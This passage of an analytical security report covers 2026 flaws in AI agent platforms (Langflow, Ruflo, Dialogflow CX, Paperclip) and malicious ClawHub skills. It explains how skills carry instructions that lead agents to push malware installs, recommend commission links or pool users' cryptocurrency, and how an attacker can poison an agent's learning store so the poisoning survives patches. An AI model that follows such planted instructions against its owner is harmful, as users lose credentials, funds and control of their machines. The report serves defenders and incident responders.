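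NVD's *CVE-2026-77087 Detail* (2026), the rebinding flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the same version as Layani, 0.3.1. Paperclip's *v0.3.0* (2026) came out on March 9, and the developers were using dates as version numbers by March 18, when *v2026.318.0* (2026) came out, so 0.3.1 probably appeared between the two. But Layani also describes the hostname check as hardening added after 2026.416.0, and the security company Field Effect says that 2026.416.0 fixed all three flaws. Operators can avoid this uncertainty about the versions by running a current release.

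The rebinding flaw received its CVE only on August 21. Until then, a company that tracked vulnerabilities by CVE alone could have missed it.

### Evidence of real attacks

GCVE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026) includes an entry marking the 10.0 flaw, CVE-2026-41679, as exploited, based on an incident response team's report of a successful attack. The entry, dated August 17, comes from a list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the network of European incident response teams. An SC Media headline also described the flaw as exploited, but the article covers Oasis's research and reports no victims.

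The entry gives a confidence of 75% and lists the type of exploitation as unknown. It identifies no victim or attacker. Attackers have therefore probably used this flaw, but the scale is unknown. The entry does not cover the other two flaws.

On April 23, CISA recorded only proof-of-concept code for the flaw. Field Effect's *Technical details disclosed for a max-severity Paperclip vulnerability* (2026) reports that by August 6 a module for it was available in Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made attacks. Someone with little skill could then have attacked any unpatched server they could reach.

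### One edit permission in Google's Dialogflow CX

A hosted platform avoids the problem of operators who don't upgrade, because the provider installs the fix, but customers depend on the provider to keep agents isolated from one another. On July 7, 2026, the data security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Dialogflow CX, the Google Cloud service for building chatbots and voice assistants.

Dialogflow CX developers can add Code Blocks, pieces of Python code that run during a conversation. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that all agents with Code Blocks in the same Google Cloud project shared one Google-managed execution environment. A file in that environment ran every agent's Code Blocks, and a Code Block could overwrite that file. An attacker who could edit one agent could therefore replace the file and run their own code whenever any of these agents used a Code Block.

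The attacker could then read conversations and make the chatbots send messages, such as a request to re-enter a password. The attacker could also restore the original Code Block, so that the console looked normal while the altered file kept running.

As in Paperclip, the Dialogflow attacker ran code by using a permission to change an agent's settings, and running code was an intended feature. But a stranger could attack Paperclip by registering, while the Dialogflow attacker already needed permission to edit an agent. The Hacker News (2026) says this requirement limits the realistic attackers to malicious insiders and people using a compromised developer account. Varonis showed control of only the shared environment for Code Blocks, not of the rest of Google's platform.

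Google also had a flaw closer to Paperclip's import route. *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a missing authorization check in how Dialogflow CX imports playbooks, which define how an agent handles a conversation. A user with certain roles could import a malicious playbook and potentially take over the whole Google Cloud project. Google patched the flaw on March 15.

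Varonis reported its finding in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished in June, and nobody assigned the flaw a CVE. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google Cloud spokesperson said that Google had "fully mitigated" the problem, knew of no customer compromise, and required no action from customers. Varonis also knows of no attacks, but it says both companies recommend checking past playbook changes for anything suspicious. Google's logs did not record the overwritten file, so customers can look only for the edit that would have started an attack.

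## Langflow and Ruflo: attacks within hours and damage that outlasts the patch

In Paperclip, an agent's settings could contain a command. Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents and other AI workflows, goes further by making running users' code its central feature. Users build a workflow, or flow, by placing components on a screen and connecting them. A component might be a chat input, a model or a database query. No fixed set of components could cover every company's systems, so users can also write their own in Python. The server runs that Python when it assembles the flow.

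The same server holds the keys that the flows use. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) lists database connections and keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud service as typical contents of an installation. Anyone who can submit a component can therefore take them.

Running users' code is a legitimate feature, as in Paperclip's process adapter. Levin (2026) explains in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* that ordinary security scanners flag the places where Langflow runs supplied code, but most of these alarms are false. The important thing to check is whether a stranger can reach any of those places without logging in.

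### Two functions that strangers could reach

Attackers had already used one such gap in 2025. Langflow's function for validating the code of custom components ran that code without requiring a login, so a stranger could run commands on the server. This flaw, CVE-2025-3248, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, CISA added it in May 2025 to that catalog, the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used.

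The developers fixed the flaw by requiring a login, but the function still ran code for logged-in users. Vulners' *CVE-2026-6543 Authenticated Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Langflow Code Validation Endpoint* lists that as a flaw too, though an operator who trusts every user with the server's rights might not consider it one.

The 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in build_public_tmp, a function that is supposed to work without a login. A Langflow user can make a flow public so that other people can chat with it. When a visitor starts a chat, the function loads the stored flow and assembles it. But if the visitor sent a complete flow of their own, the function used that instead. A stranger could therefore send a flow containing a component with their own Python code. While assembling the flow, the server ran that code with the server's full rights and no sandbox.

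Levin tested this on an installation with the default options and a flow that only repeated the user's message. He had locked the flow against changes, but the attack still worked because it replaces the flow for one request and never edits the stored copy. His code overwrote the installation's front page.

The attacker needed the identifier of a public flow, which appears in the links people share. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, describes how an attacker could get one without a shared link. Langflow logged visitors in automatically by default, so a stranger could request an administrator's token and use it to create a public flow. On an installation like that, the flaw probably gave the attacker little extra access, because an administrator can already run code through the ordinary build function. Upgrading alone would still let strangers run code that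 way, so BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* also tells operators to turn off automatic login.

The 2025 fix did not suit this function, because public flows are meant for people without accounts. The advisory rates the flaw 9.3 under CVSS 4.0 and recommends that the function stop accepting flows from visitors and run only stored ones.

### From the advisory to stolen keys in 25 hours

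Sysdig, which sells software for detecting attacks on cloud systems, set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys within hours of the advisory and recorded what happened to them.

| Time (UTC) | Time since the advisory | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 17, 20:05 | 0 | The advisory appears on GitHub |
| March 18, 16:04 | 19 hours 59 minutes | First attack on a decoy |
| March 18, 16:39 | 20 hours 34 minutes | Sustained scanning of several decoys begins |
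| March 18, 20:55 | 24 hours 50 minutes | An attacker starts reading keys and passwords |

The first attacks were automated tests. Four internet addresses sent the same code, which ran a harmless command and sent the result to an outside server. The requests looked like those of Nuclei, a common scanning tool. Its public collection had no test for this flaw yet, so someone had probably written one privately.

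Attackers with their own scripts followed about an hour later. One listed the server's folders, read the file of user accounts, and tried to download a second program from a server prepared in advance. The most thorough attacker copied the environment variables, which are the settings a program receives when it starts. In Langflow, these usually include API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. This attacker then searched for databases and configuration files and read the secrets stored in them.

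Sysdig counted six addresses in 48 hours, but only two operators may have used them. Sysdig thinks one operator was probably behind the four scanning addresses and another behind the two that sent stolen data to the same server.

Sysdig recorded real attacks on decoy systems, so its data shows what attackers try to take, but not how many companies lost anything. The 20-hour figure counts from the advisory, although Levin had published the cause of the flaw and the outline of the attack five weeks earlier, on February 10. His post describes the flaw as already fixed, but the advisory lists every version up to 1.8.1 as affected.

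The advisory contained a complete working example of the attack. The example appears in OSV's copy, which was only 11 minutes newer than the advisory. Sysdig stresses that no public attack code existed on GitHub and that attackers worked from the advisory's description. Because the example was available, the case is good evidence of how fast attackers can adapt published code, but weaker evidence that they can devise an attack from a description that quickly.

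CISA put CVE-2026-33017 in its catalog on March 25. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017*, federal agencies had until April 8, three weeks after the first recorded attack, to apply the developers' mitigations or stop using Langflow. GCVE's copy of the entry lists the vulnerability's use in ransomware attacks as unknown.

The advisory named no fixed version, so operators could not simply install an update on the first day. The first release that BeyondMachines considers safe, 1.9.0.dev8, was a development build. Sources also differ on which versions were vulnerable. The advisory lists versions up to 1.8.1, while Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) includes 1.8.2. An operator who relied on the advisory could have updated to 1.8.2 and stopped there.

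### More flaws, and a wrong identifier

The public build function has since appeared in two more records. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* describes a nearly identical attack, with a score of 9.6, and lists 1.9.2 as the fixed version. Either the first fix was incomplete or the two records describe the same flaw with different version numbers.

The other record, CVE-2026-13448, scores 8.1 and describes a new way in. By then Langflow checked public flows against a list of forbidden components that can run code, but according to an IBM bulletin, the list omitted several agent components with that ability. Version 1.10.2 fixed this. Developers have to update such a list whenever they add a component that can run code. The advisory's original recommendation, to accept no flows from visitors, would have avoided this weakness.

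Attackers have also used other flaws in Langflow. *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), a May 29 alert from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, warned of attacks through CVE-2025-34291, which the developers had patched in December 2025. Like the flaws in OpenClaw's gateway, it involved a faulty check on where a request came from. A second CSA alert, on July 24, reported attacks through CVE-2026-0770, which has a severity score of 9.8. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that by August 6 CISA had listed CVE-2026-9198 as actively exploited. That flaw affected versions up to 1.10.0 and let strangers run code by combining several of Langflow's functions.

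IlSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, describes a critical Langflow flaw under the number CVE-2026-6148 and says version 1.4.2 fixes it. But INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6148* (2026) assigns that number to a database flaw in a program for managing vehicle showrooms, as does VulDB's *code-projects Vehicle Showroom Management System 1.0 MonthTotalReportUpdateFunction.php BRANCH_ID sql injection*. The article may describe a real Langflow flaw under the wrong number, but its advice is unsafe either way, because the March advisory lists 1.4.2 among the versions vulnerable to CVE-2026-33017.

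### Flowise, and how long attackers take

Flowise is a similar open-source tool with more than 52,000 stars on GitHub. Its critical flaw CVE-2026-40933 lets an attacker take over a server when a logged-in user imports a malicious workflow file. Requiring a login does not prevent this, because the user is allowed to import files and may think this one is a harmless template. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Flowise Flaw Gives Attackers Full Server Control* reports that Obsidian Security analyzed the flaw and demonstrated the attack with working code. Self-hosted installations were vulnerable by default, but Flowise's own cloud service was not.

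An older Flowise flaw, CVE-2025-59528, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Flowise ran part of the settings for connecting to an outside tool server as JavaScript. SecurityWeek reports that the security company VulnCheck saw attackers exploit the flaw, which requires an API token.

These attacks did not all come as quickly as the one on Langflow in March:

| Flaw | Public since | Attacks on record by | Longest possible gap |
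|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | March 17, 2026 | March 18, 2026 | 20 hours |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-34291 | December 2025 | May 29, 2026 | About 6 months |
| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | September 2025 | April 10, 2026 | About 6½ months |

The last two gaps are upper limits, since attacks may have started well before anyone reported them. The April date for Flowise comes from GCVE. CVE-2026-33017 attracted attackers so fast because exploiting it took a single request and no login, and the advisory included an example to copy.

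Sysdig sees the case as part of a general trend. It cites data from the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 CVEs, showing that the median time from disclosure to attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to a few hours in 2024. The median includes only flaws that attackers have already used, which makes attacks in recent years look faster than they will once later ones are counted. For example, a flaw disclosed in 2024 and first attacked in 2027 is not in the data yet. The downward trend is plausible, but its size is probably exaggerated.

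Sysdig also puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days. It concludes that the main defense should be detecting attacks as they happen, and it sells products that do this. The argument has some merit, because all the attackers it recorded ran a shell command from Python and sent the output to an outside server, and software can watch for that without knowing the flaw. But this detects the attack only after the command has run. Sysdig also advises keeping Langflow off the open internet or putting a separate login in front of it, which would have stopped strangers from reaching the function.

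### Ruflo: 233 tools without a login

Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, is an open-source platform that coordinates groups of agents for the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Every tool call goes through one component, the MCP bridge. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools. Noma Security, quoted by SecurityWeek, counted 233 tools available through the bridge, including ones for running shell commands, querying databases, managing agents and storing memories.

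Ruflo's default setup used Docker, which runs programs in containers, each with its own files and processes. In that setup, the bridge accepted requests from any network and required no login. A stranger who could reach it could call the tool for terminal commands just as an agent would, without having to inject code as in Langflow. Noma's researcher Eli Ainhorn told Forkast that one web request was enough to run any command inside the container.

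From there the attacker could read the keys for model providers and run up charges on them, read users' stored conversations, and change what the agents had learned. The flaw, CVE-2026-59726, has a severity score of 10.0. The official description in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026) covers a shell in the bridge's container and does not mention an escape to the machine underneath. If the attacker cannot escape the container, this falls short of full takeover as defined earlier, but the keys, the conversations and control over the agents are all available from inside it.

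Noma disclosed the flaw on June 30, 2026, and Ruflo's developers released a fix within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering*. Version 3.16.3 starts in a locked-down configuration. As with Paperclip's rebinding flaw, the CVE came later, and MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026) dates it July 9.

Unlike the Langflow attacks, this one has only been demonstrated, as far as anyone has reported. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026) lists a public exploit but no evidence of real attacks, and says the flaw is not in CISA's catalog. It gives a statistical estimate of a 6.2% chance that attackers will use the flaw within 30 days, higher than the estimate for 93% of CVEs. The software company Action1's *CVE-2026-59726* also mentions no verified attacks.

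### Memory that stays wrong after the patch

Ruflo's agents keep part of their long-term memory in a learning store, a database of patterns that they consult in later tasks. An attacker who controlled the bridge could write to this store directly, without using planted text to mislead an agent.

Suppose the attacker adds a pattern that recommends a software package they control for a common programming task. The operator then installs version 3.16.3. The bridge now rejects strangers, so the attacker cannot get back in. But the pattern is still in the database, and the new version still reads it. When a developer next asks for help with that task, the agent may recommend the package or install it.

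The patch repairs the code that let the attacker write to memory, but it cannot identify which entries the attacker wrote. SC Media calls this a new class of risk, which is partly true. Intruders have long left hidden accounts and programs behind to survive a patch, but security software can look for those. A false memory is ordinary text stored where ordinary text belongs, so a malware scanner would not detect it. It is less clear how well this attack works, because the official description lists poisoning the learning store as something an attacker could do but gives no measure of how often a planted pattern would change an agent's answers.

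### What recovery requires

SC Media lists three steps for an installation that outsiders could reach before it was patched: replacing the credentials, auditing the memory, and rebuilding the containers from a clean image. Each step addresses possible damage that upgrading does not fix.

As with OpenClaw's leaked tokens, upgrading does not cancel a stolen API key, so the operator has to cancel the old keys as well as create new ones. BeyondMachines advises Langflow operators to isolate the server before changing its keys, because an attacker who still has access can read the replacements. Langflow operators also have to replace the database passwords and cloud credentials that Sysdig saw attackers collect. The theft of conversations cannot be undone, so users should also change any password they typed into a chat.

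Rebuilding the container from the developers' original image removes programs that the attacker installed in it. A saved copy of the running container would preserve the attacker's changes. Rebuilding usually does not clean the memory, because operators normally keep databases in separate storage that survives when a container is replaced. That storage can also hold files the attacker left.

The memory audit is the hardest step. If the operator has a backup from before the server was exposed, they can restore it or compare it with the current memory and examine every difference. Dates on the entries are weak evidence, since an attacker with a shell and database access could have changed them. Without a trustworthy backup, the safest choice is to delete the memory, although the agents then lose whatever they had learned.

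A version number therefore shows what code a server is running now, but not whether an attacker got in before the upgrade. A server upgraded on the 20th day, the median in Sysdig's figures, could have been under an attacker's control for the previous 19. Upgrading may also leave the flaw in place. Ruflo's flaw was in a deployment file, and operators often keep their own edited copies of such files. Someone who installs 3.16.3 but starts it with an old copy should check that the bridge is closed.

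If a firewall kept outsiders away from the bridge the whole time, upgrading is enough, because they could not have used this flaw to get in. If the bridge was open to the internet, clean logs do not prove that nobody broke in, because an attacker who could run any command in the container could also have edited the logs stored there. Records kept elsewhere, such as a provider's log of when and from where each key was used, are harder to tamper with.

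## ClawHub: malicious plug-ins for OpenClaw

The attacks on Paperclip, Langflow and Ruflo each relied on a missing or faulty check. A malicious skill doesn't need such a flaw, because the user installs it and OpenClaw gives its text to the model as trusted instructions. Only 28 of the 470 official OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified concern the distribution of plug-ins and skills. Yet in February 2026 alone, security companies found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry.

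### From a stranger's account to the model

A skill is a folder with instructions in a file named SKILL.md. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for *Context Matters*. They found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills, compared with 12 to 16% elsewhere.

In early 2026, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. ClawHub stores the uploaded files itself, which avoids a weakness in the other two marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. Their install tools fetch skills from the publisher's GitHub repository. If the publisher has changed their account name, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put different files at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed to this, one with 2,032 downloads, and reserved the old names so that nobody else could take them.

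A user installs a skill from ClawHub by typing one command that includes the skill's name. OpenClaw then saves the skill's folder in the agent's workspace. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a skill in the workspace takes priority over any other skill with the same name, so a downloaded skill could replace one that came with the program.

Sources differ on when the model sees the text. Suwansathit and colleagues say OpenClaw puts the whole SKILL.md file in the prompt at the start of a session. *Skills System*, a set of notes on the official documentation, gives a figure of about 24 tokens (fragments of words) per skill, enough only for its name, description and location. In that case the model would read the rest when a task required it.

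OpenClaw does not filter a skill's text, and the model cannot distinguish it from the operator's own instructions. The model may therefore follow instructions in a skill to run a shell command, read a file or contact a server with the operator's authority, even if the operator has read only the skill's name and description.

### The fake Yahoo Finance skill

One skill on ClawHub promised stock data from Yahoo Finance. Suwansathit and colleagues examined it and found that it did nothing with financial data. The attack went as follows:

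1. The skill's instructions claim that it needs a helper program, whose name resembles OpenClaw's own. They warn that stock lookups will not work without it.
2. The agent reads this and tells the user to install the program. Real skills often have requirements too, so the request looks normal.
3. The user follows the instructions. On Windows, this means downloading an archive and running the program inside. On a Mac, it means copying a command from a web page into the terminal.
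4. The Mac command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it with the user's rights.

The security company Koi (2026) downloaded a program from the same server and identified it as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, chat sessions and the keys that developers use to log in to other machines. The attacker could have sent any other program the same way, so the user had in effect given the attacker control of the machine.

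OpenClaw's command rules did not stop this attack because they apply only to commands that the agent sends, and here the user ran the command. A stricter list of permitted commands would not have stopped it either, nor would the sandbox, which confines the agent's tool calls but not the user's terminal. Only the persuasion happened in the model's context, though Suwansathit and colleagues write that the attack ran "entirely within the LLM context".

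If the agent had run the command itself, the rules would have applied. But a user who has just read that the skill needs a helper program would probably approve the request.

Scanning the skill would not have revealed the harmful program either, because the skill contained only text and links. The attacker had encrypted the data in the Windows archive and put the program that loads it at a separate address. The Mac command was encoded, and it displayed a plausible web address while contacting a different one. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the attacker can also replace a command kept on an outside page without changing the published skill, so a scan result that was correct one day could be wrong the next.

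Suwansathit and colleagues say these disguises get past the registry's scanners. But Unit 42 reports that ClawHub added its scanners in response to the February reports, so there may have been none when the skill first appeared. The skill's text was also a strong clue. A scanner that reads instructions could flag any skill that tells users to download a program from an unknown site, although it would also flag some legitimate ones.

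### ClawHavoc

The Yahoo Finance skill resembled hundreds of others. At the start of February, Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and checked every finding himself. He found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used nearly identical tactics. Koi named this campaign ClawHavoc.

Secure Blink dates the first wave of at least 14 malicious skills to January 27–29. By February 1 the total had passed 230 across ClawHub and GitHub.

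The attackers chose skills that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube tools, 51 finance and social media tools, and 34 trading bots for the prediction market Polymarket. Another 29 had names that people could easily type by mistake for "clawhub". Koi's categories add up to 345, slightly more than its total, so the individual figures are approximate. Many entries were copies of another entry with random letters added to the name. Koi's list includes 24 versions of the Yahoo Finance skill.

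Six malicious skills fell outside the main campaign. Three cryptocurrency skills asked users to install a fake login tool. A supposed weather skill read the agent's settings file, where OpenClaw users keep API keys, and sent the contents to an outside address.

The remaining two skills most resembled the earlier takeovers. They offered a working search of Polymarket, but one line among hundreds in the script opened a connection that let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The line ran during a normal search, so the user did not have to install anything else. If the script ran outside a sandbox, this was a full takeover. OpenClaw's command rules could at most check the command that started the script, not what the script did afterwards. Unlike the Yahoo Finance skill, these two contained the harmful line themselves, so a careful code review could have found it.

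By February 16, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had raised its count of malicious skills to 824. The new finds included fake security scanners. Koi offers its own skill, Clawdex, which checks other skills against Koi's list of malicious ones. Clawdex may help, but users have to distinguish it from the fake scanners that have appeared on ClawHub.

Antiy, a Chinese security company, reached a higher count than Koi, although Antiy's count has an earlier date. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that by February 5 researchers had linked 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Antiy's count may include deleted entries or several versions of the same skill, but that is a guess. If the link to 12 accounts is right, ClawHub could have removed all of these packages by banning those accounts.

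### Why the published rates differ

Koi's first audit puts the rate of malicious skills at 12%. *ClawdPwned*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, classes 49 of 2,556 skills (2%) as likely malicious, in a sample almost the same size as Koi's. It judges skills against the OWASP LLM Top 10, a list of common risks in software built on language models.

Different definitions can explain only part of this gap, since both audits counted skills that steal passwords or install hidden programs. Timing may explain more of it. The campaign's uploads came within about a week, and Koi then gave ClawHub a list of skills to remove. The two samples differ by 301 skills, about the size of the campaign, so the ICLR sample may date from just before most of the uploads or just after the removals. Copies also affect the comparison, because Koi counted every near-identical entry. That is reasonable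 for measuring how polluted the registry was, but it makes one campaign look like hundreds of independent threats.

The ICLR paper also reports that 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information. That percentage cannot refer to the 49, because 45 of 49 is 91.8% and 46 of 49 is 93.9%. It probably describes a larger group of flagged skills.

Bitdefender, another security company, found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analyzed in the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42. Others quote the figure as about 20%. Bitdefender may not have analyzed the whole registry, so its figure is compatible with Koi's 12% for the same period.

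The rates of 26% and 36% measure something else. Holzbauer and colleagues trace the 26.1% to a study of 31,132 skills on two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. The study counted skills with a vulnerability, such as an opening for hidden commands or a way for data to leak, which an honest developer can introduce by accident.

The 36.82% comes from the security company Snyk, which examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh. It includes skills with weaknesses as minor as an API key left in a file, which mainly endangers the key's owner. Snyk found critical flaws, including malware, in 13.4% of the skills. But the title of its report, as Holzbauer and colleagues cite it, includes the phrase "1467 Malicious Payloads". Since 1,467 is 36.82% of 3,984, Snyk seems to have counted every skill with a weakness as malicious in the title.

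| Rate | Source | Sample | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Koi | 2,857, all of ClawHub | Malicious skills, including copies | Start of February 2026 |
| 7.7% | Koi | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious skills, including copies | February 16, 2026 |
| 2% | *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 public skills | Likely malicious skills | Early 2026 |
| About 17% | Bitdefender, in Unit 42 | Skills it analyzed | Malicious payloads | Early February 2026 |
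| 26.1% | Study cited by Holzbauer and colleagues | 31,132 on two other marketplaces | Any vulnerability | Before late May 2026 |
| 36.82% | Snyk, in Holzbauer and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub and Skills.sh | Any weakness | February 2026 |

Koi's estimate that roughly one in eight ClawHub skills was malicious in early February is the best available, because Koi examined every entry and a person confirmed each finding. Within two weeks, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but the registry grew even faster, so the malicious share fell to 7.7%. A user's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on how often those skills are downloaded, so neither figure measures it.

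### Scanners that rarely agree

Automated scanners flag a much larger share of skills than Koi's audit did. Holzbauer and colleagues collected the results from ClawHub's two scanners. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, flagged 36.2% of the skills it had scanned, and OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 41.9%. The researchers also ran an analysis with the language model GPT-5.3, which flagged 38.8%, and a scanner from the network equipment company Cisco, which flagged only 16.7%.

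Most of these warnings must be false alarms if Koi's count is even roughly right. If 7.7% of skills were malicious and OpenClaw's scanner caught all of them, fewer than one in five of its warnings would concern a malicious skill. Users who see so many false alarms may learn to ignore the warnings.

The scanners also flag different skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five of them on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 72% of those were each flagged by only one scanner, and all five scanners flagged just 33.

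The researchers then tested whether the project around a skill could explain a warning. A skill that reads passwords is suspicious by itself, but less so inside the repository of a password manager. They randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and its repository from the skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as serious, and could download 2,887 of them. A language model compared each skill with the project's description and up to three of its files. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

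This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms. It does not mean that 0.52% of all skills are malicious, because the sample contained only skills that two tools had already flagged. The sample also excluded ClawHub, whose skills have no linked repository to compare, so the ClawHavoc skills were not tested.

The method can also miss attacks. The 15 pairs all came from repositories that looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in a respectable-looking repository could pass. Two researchers examined 18 flagged repositories by hand and judged all benign. But if 15% of flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The check therefore supports the finding that most warnings were false, but it is too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.52%.

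Holzbauer and colleagues recommend treating a scanner's result as a reason to investigate further rather than as a final judgment. Adding the repository check cost them about one cent per skill, so marketplaces could afford to run it regularly.

### ClawHub's checks before and after the campaign

When the campaign began, an attacker needed little more than a GitHub account at least a week old to publish skills on ClawHub. The age requirement slows down attackers who need new accounts, but they can create them in advance, and one account could publish hundreds of skills.

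Steinberger began letting users report skills on February 2 or 3, according to Secure Blink. ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three users had reported it. Reports can catch a skill that visibly misbehaves, but only if its first victims notice the problem. They have little reason to notice a data stealer, or a malicious skill that also works as promised, like the two Polymarket tools.

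ClawHub then added VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan, and began blocking downloads of skills classed as malicious. Users see the results on each skill's page before they install it. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* lists the labels as Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious. Staff can also review skills, remove them and ban their publishers.

VirusTotal is best at recognizing files that antivirus companies already know. ClawHub's own scanner also compares what a skill declares with what it appears to do, which can expose an undeclared need for a password or a program. In one report, it flagged a skill that relied on a command-line program but did not list it as a requirement. The Yahoo Finance skill, however, openly listed its required program, which was malicious. Comparing declarations with behavior would not catch that unless the scanner also judged whether the requirement made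 sense.

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five harmful skills that the new checks had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same kind of false requirement as ClawHavoc, but with a different server and data-stealing program. One of the two had a Pass label and the other had no verdict.

A third skill, omnicogg, had a malicious command at the start of a text file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and VirusTotal returned a clean result. The security company JFrog described the skill publicly in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. The scanners' size limit explains why they missed the skill, but not why it remained available two months later. A registry could refuse any skill with a 22-megabyte text file.

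The other two skills worked without malware. One gave financial advice and told the agent to recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission. It fetched the product list from the publisher's site each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for the launch of a new token, which the publisher could buy first at the lowest price. Neither skill gave its publisher control of the host, but both used the agent against its owner's interests. An antivirus program is unlikely to flag a list of links or a payment, so finding such schemes requires someone who understands what the instructions are for.

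OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five examples show that the checks have gaps, but not how often a malicious skill gets through. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, including Koi's product, so Koi and Unit 42 both have a commercial interest in the problem. On June 1, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. Another scanner may catch some malicious skills that the others miss, but it has the same difficulty with commands that a skill fetches only after installation.

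According to its documentation, ClawHub does not maintain or patch third-party skills. It can remove a listing, but that does not undo what an installed skill has already done. Unit 42 found early skills that created a scheduled task on the user's machine, and the task kept contacting the attacker after the user had deleted the skill.

### An ordinary package compromise: Microsoft's agent-framework

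Attackers uploaded malicious packages to software registries long before agents existed, and a case from November 2026 shows how a skill differs from an ordinary package. Developers install Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents, from PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. On November 17, an attacker published two releases of the toolkit, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, that contained a program for stealing credentials.

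IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* reports that both releases came from the genuine Microsoft publisher account, so the attacker did not use a lookalike name. None of the reports covered in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) explains how the attacker got permission to publish.

Python is designed to run certain files in its package folder every time it starts, and the attacker included such a file in the releases. The stealer therefore ran whenever a developer started Python in that environment, even for an unrelated program. The genuine framework kept working, so users had no obvious sign of trouble.

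The stealer copied passwords and keys from settings files and from up to 300 other running programs. It also requested new access tokens from cloud services. Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) lists credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud, GitHub Actions and other automated build systems among the targets. Build systems can publish software, so an attacker who controls one may be able to put malicious code into more packages. StepSecurity, another company that analyzed the releases, warned that replacing stored passwords does not cancel tokens that a cloud service has already issued. No one has confirmed that any service issued a token to the stealer.

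*Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the attacker published the two versions within roughly half an hour, uploading the second after PyPI had already quarantined the first. Both were gone from PyPI in less than an hour, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. The number of affected systems is unclear. Help Net Security gives 192,534 downloads a month for the package, but IT-Administrator notes that the public figures cover the whole project, not the two malicious versions alone. Even a few downloads could do serious harm, because a single build system can store credentials for many projects.

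Microsoft told affected developers to rebuild their environments and replace every credential accessible from them, because returning to the clean version was not enough. ETN reports that Microsoft also closed the framework's source code repository as a precaution and, at the end of November, could not say when it would reopen.

Both the Microsoft attacker and the ClawHub attackers exploited people's trust in what they install. The Microsoft attacker needed publishing rights to a well-known package, while the ClawHub attackers needed only accounts of their own. The Microsoft releases contained code that ran automatically, but most ClawHavoc skills contained only a request, which an agent had to repeat and a user had to follow.

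This difference also affects detection. Reviewers could compare 1.26.1 with the clean 1.26.0, but a new skill from an unknown publisher has no clean version to compare it with, and its harmful part may be an ordinary sentence.

Developers also had a simple defense in lock files, which record the exact package versions a project uses. A project whose lock file specified 1.26.0 would have kept installing that clean release. Only a project that added or updated the package while the malicious versions were available would have recorded one of them. IT-Administrator's claim that lock files would not have protected anyone is therefore too broad.

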